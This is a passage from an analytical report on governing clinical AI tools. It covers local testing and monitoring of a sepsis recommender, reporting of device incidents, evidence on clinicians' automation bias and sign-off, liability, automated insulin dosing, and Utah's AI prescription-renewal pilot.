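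Small samples limit what any of these tests can show. With 100 sepsis cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%, and with the 20 cases from the wards, anywhere from 58% to 92%. The hospital would have to test about 5,000 ward patients to find 100 with sepsis.

### Monitoring after launch

Suppose the emergency department still sees 1,000 such patients a month, and version B makes about 170 proposals. Even if nothing changes, the share of correct proposals will vary by chance between about 40% and 55% in most months. The committee could therefore tell the responsible clinician to investigate any month below 40%, and to suspend the software immediately if it proposes a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy.

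Monitoring is harder to interpret than a shadow test because doctors now act on the output. If a doctor gives an antibiotic early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the laboratory may fail to grow the bacteria. A successful proposal could then look like a false alarm. The clinician should also check patients who received no proposal, for example by reviewing everyone who later went to intensive care with an infection.

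The hospital should record each proposal, what the doctor did with it and why. WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether to authorize payment for treatments, shows how useful such records can be. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Reviewers had overturned more than half of the AI's refusals, which nobody could have known without a record of both decisions. If doctors overturned a high proportion of version B's proposals, the hospital would have reason to look for faults in the software, while a rate near zero could mean that doctors had stopped checking.

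### Which hospitals test their tools

Many hospitals do much less than this. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* study, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models (University of Minnesota). Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias (Healthcare Dive). So only about 40% of all the hospitals used predictive models and had checked their accuracy locally.

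Most of these models don't plan interventions. According to EMARKETER's *Most US hospitals aren’t testing their predictive AI models for bias*, the most common clinical use was predicting the course of a patient's illness, though 44% of hospitals with predictive models used them to recommend treatments. The survey doesn't show how good the tests were, and a hospital that checked one model once might have answered yes.

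A newer federal survey (ASTP/ONC, 2025) found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their record systems in 2024, up from 66% the year before. Most hospitals evaluated models for accuracy and bias, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. Three-quarters said more than one group was responsible for evaluation, which can mean that several people check each tool or that each group assumes another has done it.

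In a survey of 2,174 hospitals, 31.5% had generative AI in their record systems in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

Local testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models. Most hospitals got their models from the company that supplied their record system. Nong's team suggested that some hospitals skip thorough testing because of its cost, because they lack the technical skill or financial incentive, or because they believe nobody requires it (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*). Others may underestimate the possible harm.

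Small, rural and independent hospitals have been slower to adopt predictive AI, which has so far limited their exposure to its risks. But they might take years to see enough sepsis cases for a useful test, even if they could afford a data scientist. Ten small hospitals that each tested 500 patients could together collect the 100 cases needed. Each hospital would still have to check that version B read its records correctly, because a pooled average could hide an error at one hospital, such as reading the wrong laboratory field. The end of the federal disclosure duty makes this cooperation more important, because these hospitals will have the most trouble getting the vendor's test results.

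### Reporting harm

If a medical device may have caused or contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days. It has the same deadline to report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device. Manufacturers have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. They have five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

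These duties don't cover software that isn't legally a device, such as the discharge tool. The Joint Commission's guidance also encourages hospitals to report AI safety events confidentially. Confidentiality makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it also means patients and the press may never hear of them.

The FDA publishes reports of medical device problems in a public, searchable database called MAUDE. A report requires only a suspicion that a device was involved, and the FDA doesn't have to confirm the cause before publishing the report. This helps reveal problems early, but makes it very hard to tell whether AI caused them.

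TruDi, a surgical navigation system, illustrates the difficulty. It shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, which take place close to the brain and major arteries. It guides surgeons more than it plans operations, but an investigator would face the same problem with version B. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes how Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added a machine-learning algorithm to TruDi in 2021.

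The FDA had received eight reports about TruDi before AI was added to it and has received about 100 since, according to Tom's Hardware. Operations with the AI version injured at least ten people, MedBound Times reports. Most of the reports involved TruDi giving surgeons the wrong location for their instruments, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel. Two patients who had strokes have sued. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent set "as a goal only 80 percent accuracy" for some of the new technology before adding it.

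Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi, its AI and the alleged injuries (Futurism). Integra says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Acclarent denies the claims in both lawsuits and says it distributed the system but didn't design or manufacture it.

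Integra is right that the reports prove little. The device had been on sale for only about three years before the change, and the database doesn't record how many operations used each version. If surgeons used TruDi twelve times as often afterwards, the rate of reports per operation would hardly have changed. A navigation system can also show the wrong position without any AI, because the patient's head has moved or the scan is badly aligned. Publicity can increase reporting, and some injuries never reach the database.

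But the same gaps prevent the reports from showing that the AI is safe. A rise from eight to about 100 is large enough to justify an investigation with better data. Investigators would need the number of operations done with each version and the logs from those that went wrong. If the logs were complete enough, they could run the same cases through the old and new software and see whether the displayed positions differed. The FDA may have trouble with this because, according to insiders cited by Tom's Hardware, 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of its divisions have left or lost their jobs.

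Hospitals can make their incident reports on AI software more informative by saving the software version, the data it read, its proposal and the doctor's response. Suppose a patient with sepsis dies after the software proposes an antibiotic that doesn't work against the infection. A report noting only that AI software was in use would do little to explain the error. With the saved records, an investigator might find that the software had read last year's laboratory result because a technician had connected it to the wrong field. The hospital could then correct the connection the same day and warn other hospitals to check theirs.

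## Clinician review of each recommendation

A clinician's sign-off should stop a mistake before it reaches a patient, while hospital staff can use incident records to explain it afterward. If version B of the sepsis system bases its proposal on last year's laboratory result, a doctor who opens the current report can see the conflict and reject the proposal. A doctor who reads only version B's summary has nothing to compare it with and will probably approve the proposal.

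### What a reviewer needs

Sign-off can prevent harm if the reviewer has information from outside the system, time to use it, the skill to judge the proposal, the authority to refuse it, and feedback on how earlier decisions turned out. A hospital's records can show a signature on every order even when one or more of these is missing.

Doctors reviewing AI advice don't always go back to independent information, even when it is in the room. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a paper chart, a monitor and a screen of dosing advice. The doctors thought the advice came from an AI, though the researchers had written it. Each doctor chose doses of fluid and of a blood-pressure drug for six patients with sepsis, then saw the advice and chose again. Eye-tracking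 glasses worked for 19 of the doctors, who looked at dangerous advice 37% more than at safe advice but didn't look at the chart or the monitor any more often. They had studied both a few minutes earlier and may have remembered enough, but a doctor who sees version B's proposal before examining the patient would have no earlier examination to draw on.

Logs can easily show when clinicians spend too little time on a review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied using a matching program, and that they denied more than 300,000 in two months. Cigna disputed the report. Those doctors were reviewing payments, but a hospital that found 1.2-second approvals of antibiotics would know that nobody had opened the chart. A review can also come too late. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, some clinicians used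 to write up a visit after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so software that checked their notes could only warn them afterwards.

The least skilled clinicians often gain the most from advice. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026), non-specialists chose the right emergency treatment for a stroke in 60% of cases on their own and in 85% with a language model's help. Experts did not improve significantly. But inexperienced clinicians are also easier to mislead. The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes a mammography experiment in which wrong AI advice cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from about 80% to 20%. The accuracy of the most experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%.

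A clinician's lack of authority to refuse a recommendation is harder to spot. Even without a formal rule against refusing, a manager may ask about every refusal and never about an approval. In Festor's simulation, a researcher playing the bedside nurse tried to talk doctors out of their decisions and succeeded only 5% of the time. A manager might succeed more often because, unlike a nurse, a manager can discipline a doctor.

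Feedback doesn't always correct a reviewer's mistakes, according to one of the few experiments on choosing a treatment. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 doctors to treat 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors saw each result immediately, but still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. As a result, about five fewer of each doctor's 30 "less sensitive" patients recovered than if both groups had received the drug at the higher rate.

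The doctors had no chart or medical knowledge to check the label against, so it was reasonable to follow it at first. But they got far clearer feedback than they would on a ward, where a doctor who approves version B's antibiotic on Monday may be off duty when the patient gets worse on Thursday.

A hospital can't always tell from the acceptance rate in its records whether doctors are checking an AI system's recommendations. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and doctors accept 99.5% of its recommendations, they have caught at most one error in ten. If they accept 95%, they may have caught every error or none, and the hospital has to check a sample of decisions to find out which.

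### Experiments with wrong advice

AI's mistakes can still mislead doctors who have had AI training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

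About 70% of the participants chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors whose advice contained errors scored an average of 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The leading diagnosis was right in 76% of cases for doctors given flawed advice, compared with 91% for the others.

The trial was small and concerned diagnosis on paper. It also had no group working without AI, so the gap between the two groups combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. We therefore can't tell from the results how much worse doctors do with bad advice than with none.

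*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) shows why an unassisted comparison group matters. The AI suggested a wrong diagnosis in 51 of 140 simulated consultations, and doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of them (57%). The researchers also ran the software in the background for doctors who couldn't see it. When it was wrong, these doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40%), so some of the 29 errors would probably have happened without the AI. The difference between 57% and 40% could be due to chance.

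Some cases seem to mislead both people and software. This is a problem for sign-off even if automation bias turns out to be modest, because a reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the software can't catch them.

Festor's simulation, which looked at treatment, gives a more encouraging result. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the dangerous doses if the machine were about to give them automatically, but would also stop 29% of the safe ones.

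The researchers made detection fairly easy. They defined a dangerous dose as an extreme one, told the doctors that nobody had yet tested the AI on live patients, and put them under no time pressure. A third of the advice was dangerous. Real systems should err much less often, and people are worse at finding rare things. In a 2005 *Nature* study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching pictures for a target object missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. If the same holds for treatment advice, doctors will catch a smaller share of version B's errors than these experiments suggest, and improving the software will make each remaining error harder to catch.

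How much clinicians say they trust a system is a poor guide to what they do with its recommendations. In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), participants, who were mostly nurses, reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Good advice can reduce errors, and the largest test of this in ordinary care took place at Penda. Much of Kenya's primary care comes from clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Penda's software, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check an officer's notes as the officer types. A green mark means no concern. The officer can choose whether to open a yellow bell, but must read and acknowledge a red warning before continuing. The usual order of sign-off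 is reversed because the software reviews what the officer proposes, though the officer still makes every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in 15 Penda Health clinics, where half the clinicians were randomly given access to the AI software. Independent doctors, who didn't know which visits had involved AI, rated a sample of 5,666. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Treatment errors occurred in roughly 57% of visits without the software and 49% with it.

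The software had little effect in the first month. Treatment errors fell by 4%, which could be chance, and visits ended with a red warning about as often for clinicians who saw the warnings as for colleagues who couldn't. Penda then appointed respected colleagues as coaches and sent each clinician their rate of unresolved warnings and their rank among their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red warning fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% for clinicians who couldn't see the warnings.

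The results warrant caution, partly because OpenAI paid for the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis. Two raters who looked at the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The share of patients who said they were not feeling better after eight days did not differ significantly between the AI group (3.8%) and the comparison group (4.3%).

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, then reported a randomized trial of the software's effects on patients' health. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the software and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate favoured the software but was still compatible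 with no effect. With so few failures, the trial could rule out a large benefit but not a small one. Expert reviewers rated the AI group's treatment plans as better.

The researchers also asked experts to judge 1,000 red warnings. The experts considered 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 19.5%, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The experts thought the clinician's decision was unjustified in 72% of cases.

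Clinicians at these clinics erred more often by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice (automation bias). Some of the ignored warnings probably mattered. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch an infant's possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives, and more pressure to comply might have helped more patients.

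But pressuring clinicians to comply is risky as a general policy. Penda's rankings rewarded clinicians for following the software's advice, which improved care because the software was usually right. If an update made the software worse, the same rankings would reward clinicians for following bad advice. A hospital copying this method should rank clinicians on whether their decisions were sound, though that requires an expert to read the charts.

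Clinicians also need time to use advice well. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) describes a trial in which 92 doctors worked through five written cases about managing patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

### Skills after long use of AI

A doctor's sign-off depends on a skill that doctors may lose as they use the software. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI, comparing those from before clinics in Poland began using AI routinely with those from after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, HMP Global Learning Network reports. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.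 The study covered more than 1,400 procedures by experienced doctors, according to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*.

Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so something else may have changed, such as the workload or the mix of patients. The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention on days without the machine. Finding a growth on a screen is also a different task from choosing a drug, and there is no comparable study of drug choice.

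Clinicians at Penda seem to have learned from the software, since the share of visits in which their first entry triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. This may be because they had to commit to a plan before seeing a correction, whereas a colonoscopy system points at the growth while the doctor is still looking. That explanation is a guess, because nobody switched Penda's software off to see whether the improvement lasted.

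### When review helps and when it harms

Suppose version B makes 1,000 proposals and 50 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and overrides 3% of the 950 right ones.

- Errors caught: 50 × 0.60 = 30
- Errors that reach patients: 50 − 30 = 20
- Good proposals lost: 950 × 0.03 = 28.5

Reviewing 1,000 charts lowers the number of patients who get a bad treatment only from 50 to about 48, because the reviewer rejects almost as many good proposals as bad ones.

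Whether the review was worthwhile therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *W* be the average harm when a wrong proposal reaches a patient, and *L* the average harm when a doctor replaces a correct proposal with something worse. Review prevented 30*W* of harm and caused 28.5*L*.

| Situation | *W* | *L* | Harm prevented | Harm caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals cause severe allergic reactions; overrides lead to a slightly less suitable drug | 10 | 1 | 300 | 28.5 |
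| Both mistakes are equally harmful | 1 | 1 | 30 | 28.5 |
| Wrong proposals are slightly too broad; overrides delay treatment of septic shock | 1 | 5 | 30 | 142.5 |

Review clearly helps in the top row and does harm in the bottom one. With *e*, *c* and *f* again standing for the shares of proposals that are wrong, of errors caught and of good proposals lost, review reduces harm when:

*W* / *L* > *f*(1 − *e*) / (*c* × *e*)

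In the example the right-hand side is 0.95. As the software improves, the same reviewer can start to do more harm than good. If the company improves version B until only 1% of its proposals are wrong, the reviewer catches 6 errors and loses about 30 good proposals, so a wrong proposal would have to be about five times as harmful as a lost good one to justify the review.

The formula assumes that a doctor who catches an error then picks the right drug. If the doctor picks the right drug only 24 times out of 30, the threshold in the original example rises from 0.95 to about 1.2.

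Observed override rates also need careful interpretation. At the rates from Festor's simulation, doctors would catch about 42 of the 50 errors and stop about 276 good proposals. Those 276 overrides wouldn't necessarily harm patients, because nobody knows the ideal dose of fluid for a patient with sepsis, and the doctor's own choice may be just as good. Only overrides that leave the patient worse off should count toward *f*, and they can't be identified from a log of clicks.

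The average also doesn't show which errors the reviewer catches. Doctors are likely to notice a tenfold overdose but miss an antibiotic that is slightly wrong for the local bacteria. If so, the 30 errors they catch are more harmful than the 20 they miss, and review prevents more harm than one would infer from the count.

### Four ways to design the review

In one form of review, the doctor records a choice before seeing the AI's proposal, which should prevent the software from steering the initial judgment. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse, using 70 American doctors and written cases. Doctors averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that could be due to chance. Those using ordinary resources averaged 75%. On final diagnoses and next steps, the AI-first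 group scored about 9 points higher.

The case for deciding first is that it protects patients when the software is wrong. The trial doesn't refute this, because it wasn't designed to test it. The AI was mostly right and the researchers planted no errors, so following it was usually a good strategy.

The trial revealed a flaw that developers can fix. When doctors went first, the AI received their answers, and in 48% of sampled cases its supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The software should produce and lock its answer before it receives the doctor's, so that it provides a second opinion instead of repeating the doctor's.

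**Showing the system's uncertainty** has the most direct support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three cases contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating averaged the judgments of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

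Testing with planted errors may overstate how well the method works, because a model can probably recognise a mistake that a researcher inserted more easily than one that language models tend to make themselves. If all three models share a gap in their knowledge, they could approve a wrong proposal, and the doctor would then be less suspicious of it than before.

Uncertainty ratings are different from explanations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explaining an output doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes makes users trust wrong advice more.

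**The hospital inserts known errors.** Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The practice measures how many threats the staff catch and makes threats appear more often, which should help if Wolfe's finding carries over to the job. A hospital could plant one harmful proposal among every hundred from version B and reveal the test as soon as the doctor responded. The software would have to block the order from reaching the pharmacy.

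The evidence for planting errors in the proposals doctors review is indirect. Researchers have planted errors to study doctors but, as far as published trials show, not as a lasting safeguard on wards. A doctor who approved 20 proposals a day would see one test a week, so a hospital could measure a department within months but would need years to judge an individual fairly. Tests also take time from real patients. Still, planting errors is the only design here that continuously measures the share of errors doctors catch, and a hospital needs that measurement to tell whether its reviews do any good.

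**A second reviewer sees high-risk cases.** Suppose 200 of the 1,000 proposals are high-risk and contain 25 of the 50 errors. The first doctor misses 10 of those 25. A second doctor who also catches 60% of errors would find 6 of the 10, which cuts the total number of errors reaching patients from 20 to 14 but also rejects about 5 more good proposals. For high-risk treatments, stopping those 6 errors is usually worth losing the 5 good proposals.

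The calculation assumes that the second doctor reviews the case independently. A doctor who signs because a colleague already has contributes much less. Festor's results offer some support, since doctors stopped 83% of dangerous doses outright and either stopped or referred 92% to a senior colleague. But no senior colleague reviewed the referred cases in the simulation, and the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%, so if a hospital lets individual doctors decide when to ask, most requests will come from juniors.

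A reasonable combination of these designs for version B would be a proposal locked before the doctor chooses, a visible warning when other models disagree, a second reviewer for unusual doses, and errors planted at a low, steady rate. All of them still need testing on wards, because doctors may review differently when real patients are involved. In the Toronto radiotherapy study, doctors chose machine-made plans less often when a real patient would receive them.

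### Blame without control

Critics argue that sign-off can protect companies and hospitals more than patients. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. In their view, blame is fair when a person could foresee and control the outcome. A doctor reviewing version B can't see why it chose a drug and didn't choose the software or set the number of patients on the shift, but the doctor's name is on the order. They also argue that if the blame stops with the doctor, the people who could fix the software or the staffing have less reason to do so.

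*Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) makes a version of this argument using a research system for treating sepsis, developed at Imperial College London. It argues that clinicians have less control over such a system's decisions, and understand them less, than people usually assume when they assign responsibility. It also argues that assessments of responsibility should include the developers and safety engineers.

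Defenders of sign-off reply that patients need a particular person who must answer for their care. A licensed doctor can explain the decision to a family, has a legal duty to the patient and can lose the right to practise. If nobody signs, the system's maker can blame the hospital's data, the hospital can blame the maker, and the family may get no answer. Doctors also routinely take responsibility for things they can't inspect. They prescribe drugs whose mechanism is poorly understood and act on laboratory results without watching the test.

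The laboratory comparison is a good one, but it also supports the critics. A doctor can rely on a blood test because the laboratory has its own licence and quality checks, and remains responsible for its errors after the doctor signs the treatment order. Sign-off on AI recommendations would be fair on similar terms, with the maker answering for software faults, the hospital for how it staffs the review, and the doctor for errors that a look at the chart would have revealed. Having a named clinician is useful for accountability, but a regulator shouldn't count the signature as a safety measure unless someone has measured how often clinicians catch bad recommendations.

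### Who is liable

The law already allows patients to sue all three, but some are harder to sue than others. In the United States, a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor would have done with the same information, and that this caused the injury. Neither following the software nor overruling it is a defence in itself. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors who use AI remain responsible for the care they give.

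Courts have decided few cases about treatment advice from AI, so experiments with mock jurors are some of the best evidence of how such cases might go. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had received AI advice on a drug dose and whose patient was harmed. Participants were more lenient towards a doctor who accepted advice to give the standard dose than towards one who rejected it. They showed no similar leniency towards a doctor who rejected advice to give an unusual dose. Fear of a lawsuit might therefore push doctors to accept AI advice, at least when it looks conventional.

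A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees, though many American doctors are independent contractors, which complicates the claim. It can also be liable for its own carelessness, a principle the Darling case helped establish. A patient could argue that the hospital installed version B without testing it, ignored a run of bad proposals or left a doctor no time to review them. Monthly records of planted errors would be powerful evidence for either side, depending on whether the hospital acted on them.

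Makers are harder to hold liable. A patient can claim that a product had a defective design or inadequate warnings, but American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, which most states apply to drugs and many medical devices, a maker can usually satisfy its duty to warn by warning the doctor. The Supreme Court held in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) that federal law bars most state-law claims over the safety of devices with premarket approval. Devices cleared through the 510(k) route generally have no such protection. If version B needed premarket approval, its maker would face the toughest review but the fewest lawsuits, and an injured patient would be left mainly with claims against the doctor and the hospital. The hospital can bear even more of the cost if it has agreed by contract to cover the maker's losses.

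The European Union has made it easier to bring claims against makers. Its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient must show a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. National law still governs claims against doctors and hospitals, which usually require proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a directive to ease fault-based claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

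## Systems that act without a clinician's approval

Many people with type 1 diabetes already rely on software that doses them with insulin without a clinician's approval. Their bodies make almost none of this hormone, which lowers blood glucose, so they must take it as a drug. Too little insulin can cause a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and too much can make a person lose consciousness. A typical sensor reports glucose every five minutes, or 288 times a day, so no doctor could review a decision after every reading.

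### Automated insulin dosing

Control-IQ, the software in Tandem's insulin pump, repeats a short cycle. The thresholds here are from the original version and are given in milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood.

1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose and sends the reading to the pump.
2. The software predicts the person's glucose 30 minutes ahead.
3. If the prediction is between 112.5 and 160, the pump keeps its preset flow of insulin. Below that range it slows the flow, and below 70 it stops. Above the range it speeds up.
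4. If the prediction is above 180, the pump can also give an extra dose, at most once an hour.
5. Five minutes later a new reading arrives and the cycle starts again.

The extra dose is smaller than the full correction by design. Suppose the software predicts a glucose of 200, and one unit of insulin usually lowers this person's glucose by 45. Reaching the software's target of 110 would take (200 − 110) ÷ 45 = 2 units, minus any insulin still working from earlier doses. The software gives 60% of the result, which is 1.2 units if no earlier insulin is still working, and corrects the rest later if needed.

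Fixed limits apply regardless of the prediction. An automatic extra dose can't exceed 6 units, and the pump caps the total over two hours. If readings stop for about 20 minutes, the pump returns to the preset flow that the patient and clinician chose. The wearer still has to enter meals into the pump, and can switch the automation off.

The FDA authorized Control-IQ in December 2019 through the De Novo route, with special controls that also bind later products of the same type. Manufacturers must supply clinical data from the intended users and show in a usability study that these users can operate the device safely. They must also show that treatment stays safe when the sensor, pump and software lose contact, and the device must record critical events. Because different companies may make the parts, they must agree in advance who will investigate complaints and report injuries.

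The evidence included a randomized trial of 168 people, which Sue Brown and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. Over six months, people using Control-IQ went from spending 61% of their time in the target glucose range to spending 71%. The share stayed at 59% in the comparison group, who used a sensor and an ordinary pump. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose.

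Patients can still get hurt, sometimes by a part of the product unrelated to dosing. In 2024 Tandem recalled a version of its iPhone app that kept crashing and restarting, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down. According to the FDA's notice, there were 224 reported injuries.

Insulin dosing was a good place to begin because the software uses one drug to control the wearer's glucose level, which it measures all day. If a dose is slightly wrong, the next few readings show the error. The pump can't remove insulin, but it can stop giving more, and the wearer can eat sugar to raise their glucose. Researchers also understand glucose well enough to test a new algorithm on simulated patients first.

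A system that prescribes across many diseases has few of these advantages. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that software renewing lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, online can't measure the patient's blood pressure, but a pharmacist can. A patient who owns a monitor and uses it properly could type in a home reading, but the software would have only one reading from one day. It might also never receive data on whether the renewal did any harm.

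### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah decided to test such a system anyway through its regulatory sandbox, in which the state waives rules for a supervised, time-limited trial of a product. The state's AI policy office and licensing division signed a 12-month agreement with the startup Doctronic in October 2025, and the public learned of it in January 2026. The text is available as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite the title.

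A patient who wants to renew a prescription proves their identity online and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The software compares the photograph with a national database of pharmacy records. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, it orders a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply from the patient's pharmacy. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

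Cases that are complicated or contain conflicting information go to a doctor licensed in Utah. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point. Patients can get only a limited number of renewals before they must see a clinician, in person or by video.

The original list has 192 entries, from vitamin C to blood thinners. It leaves out controlled substances, such as opioids and stimulants. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it also excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion appears to conflict with the inclusion of spironolactone, which can raise potassium to dangerous levels. Doctors normally check for this with blood tests.

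The agreement reduces human review in three phases. In the first, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the company sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and doctors check all of them afterwards. In the last phase, doctors check 5–10% of renewals each month.

As signed, the agreement ended the first phase after 250 patients in total, little more than one for each drug on the list. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported a stricter rule at the launch: 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The state has since adopted a similar rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and its AI office must approve each move to the second phase.

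### Responsibility for a wrong renewal

Becker's reported that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its software to the same standard as a doctor. But state officials found a statement in the company's terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and a cap on damages of the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May 2026 they proposed deleting the statement and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. The state now forbids companies in the sandbox from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to carry insurance or cover the risk themselves.

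The state also assures the public that a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription and that "there is an accountable practitioner behind every order". But in the signed agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline a clinician who is only the named prescriber for a renewal and relies on the software without contact with the patient. Although an injured patient can still sue, for these renewals the state has largely given up the threat of taking away a licence, which is one of the main things that make a doctor's signature worth having.

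This arrangement at least avoids blaming doctors for decisions they didn't make. Dropping the name and holding the company solely responsible would be more honest, but federal law makes that difficult.

### The medical board's call for a halt

Utah's medical licensing board had no part in the decision, and members objected that they heard about the agreement only after the system was live. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a prescription renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the dose is still right. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment could stay on outdated treatment for years.

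The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) gives three main reasons: a doctor was still approving every renewal, several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the state received monthly reports and could cancel the pilot at any time. Officials also reminded the board that its role is advisory and invited it to review the data and future proposals.

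The first reason was a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it did not address the later phases, which are the pilot's purpose and were the board's main concern.

The state took the clinical criticism more seriously in its May memorandum. Its staff conceded that a pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient collected, but usually not their kidney function, a new diagnosis, or a doctor's decision to stop one of the drugs. They also conceded that missing information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what Doctronic does.

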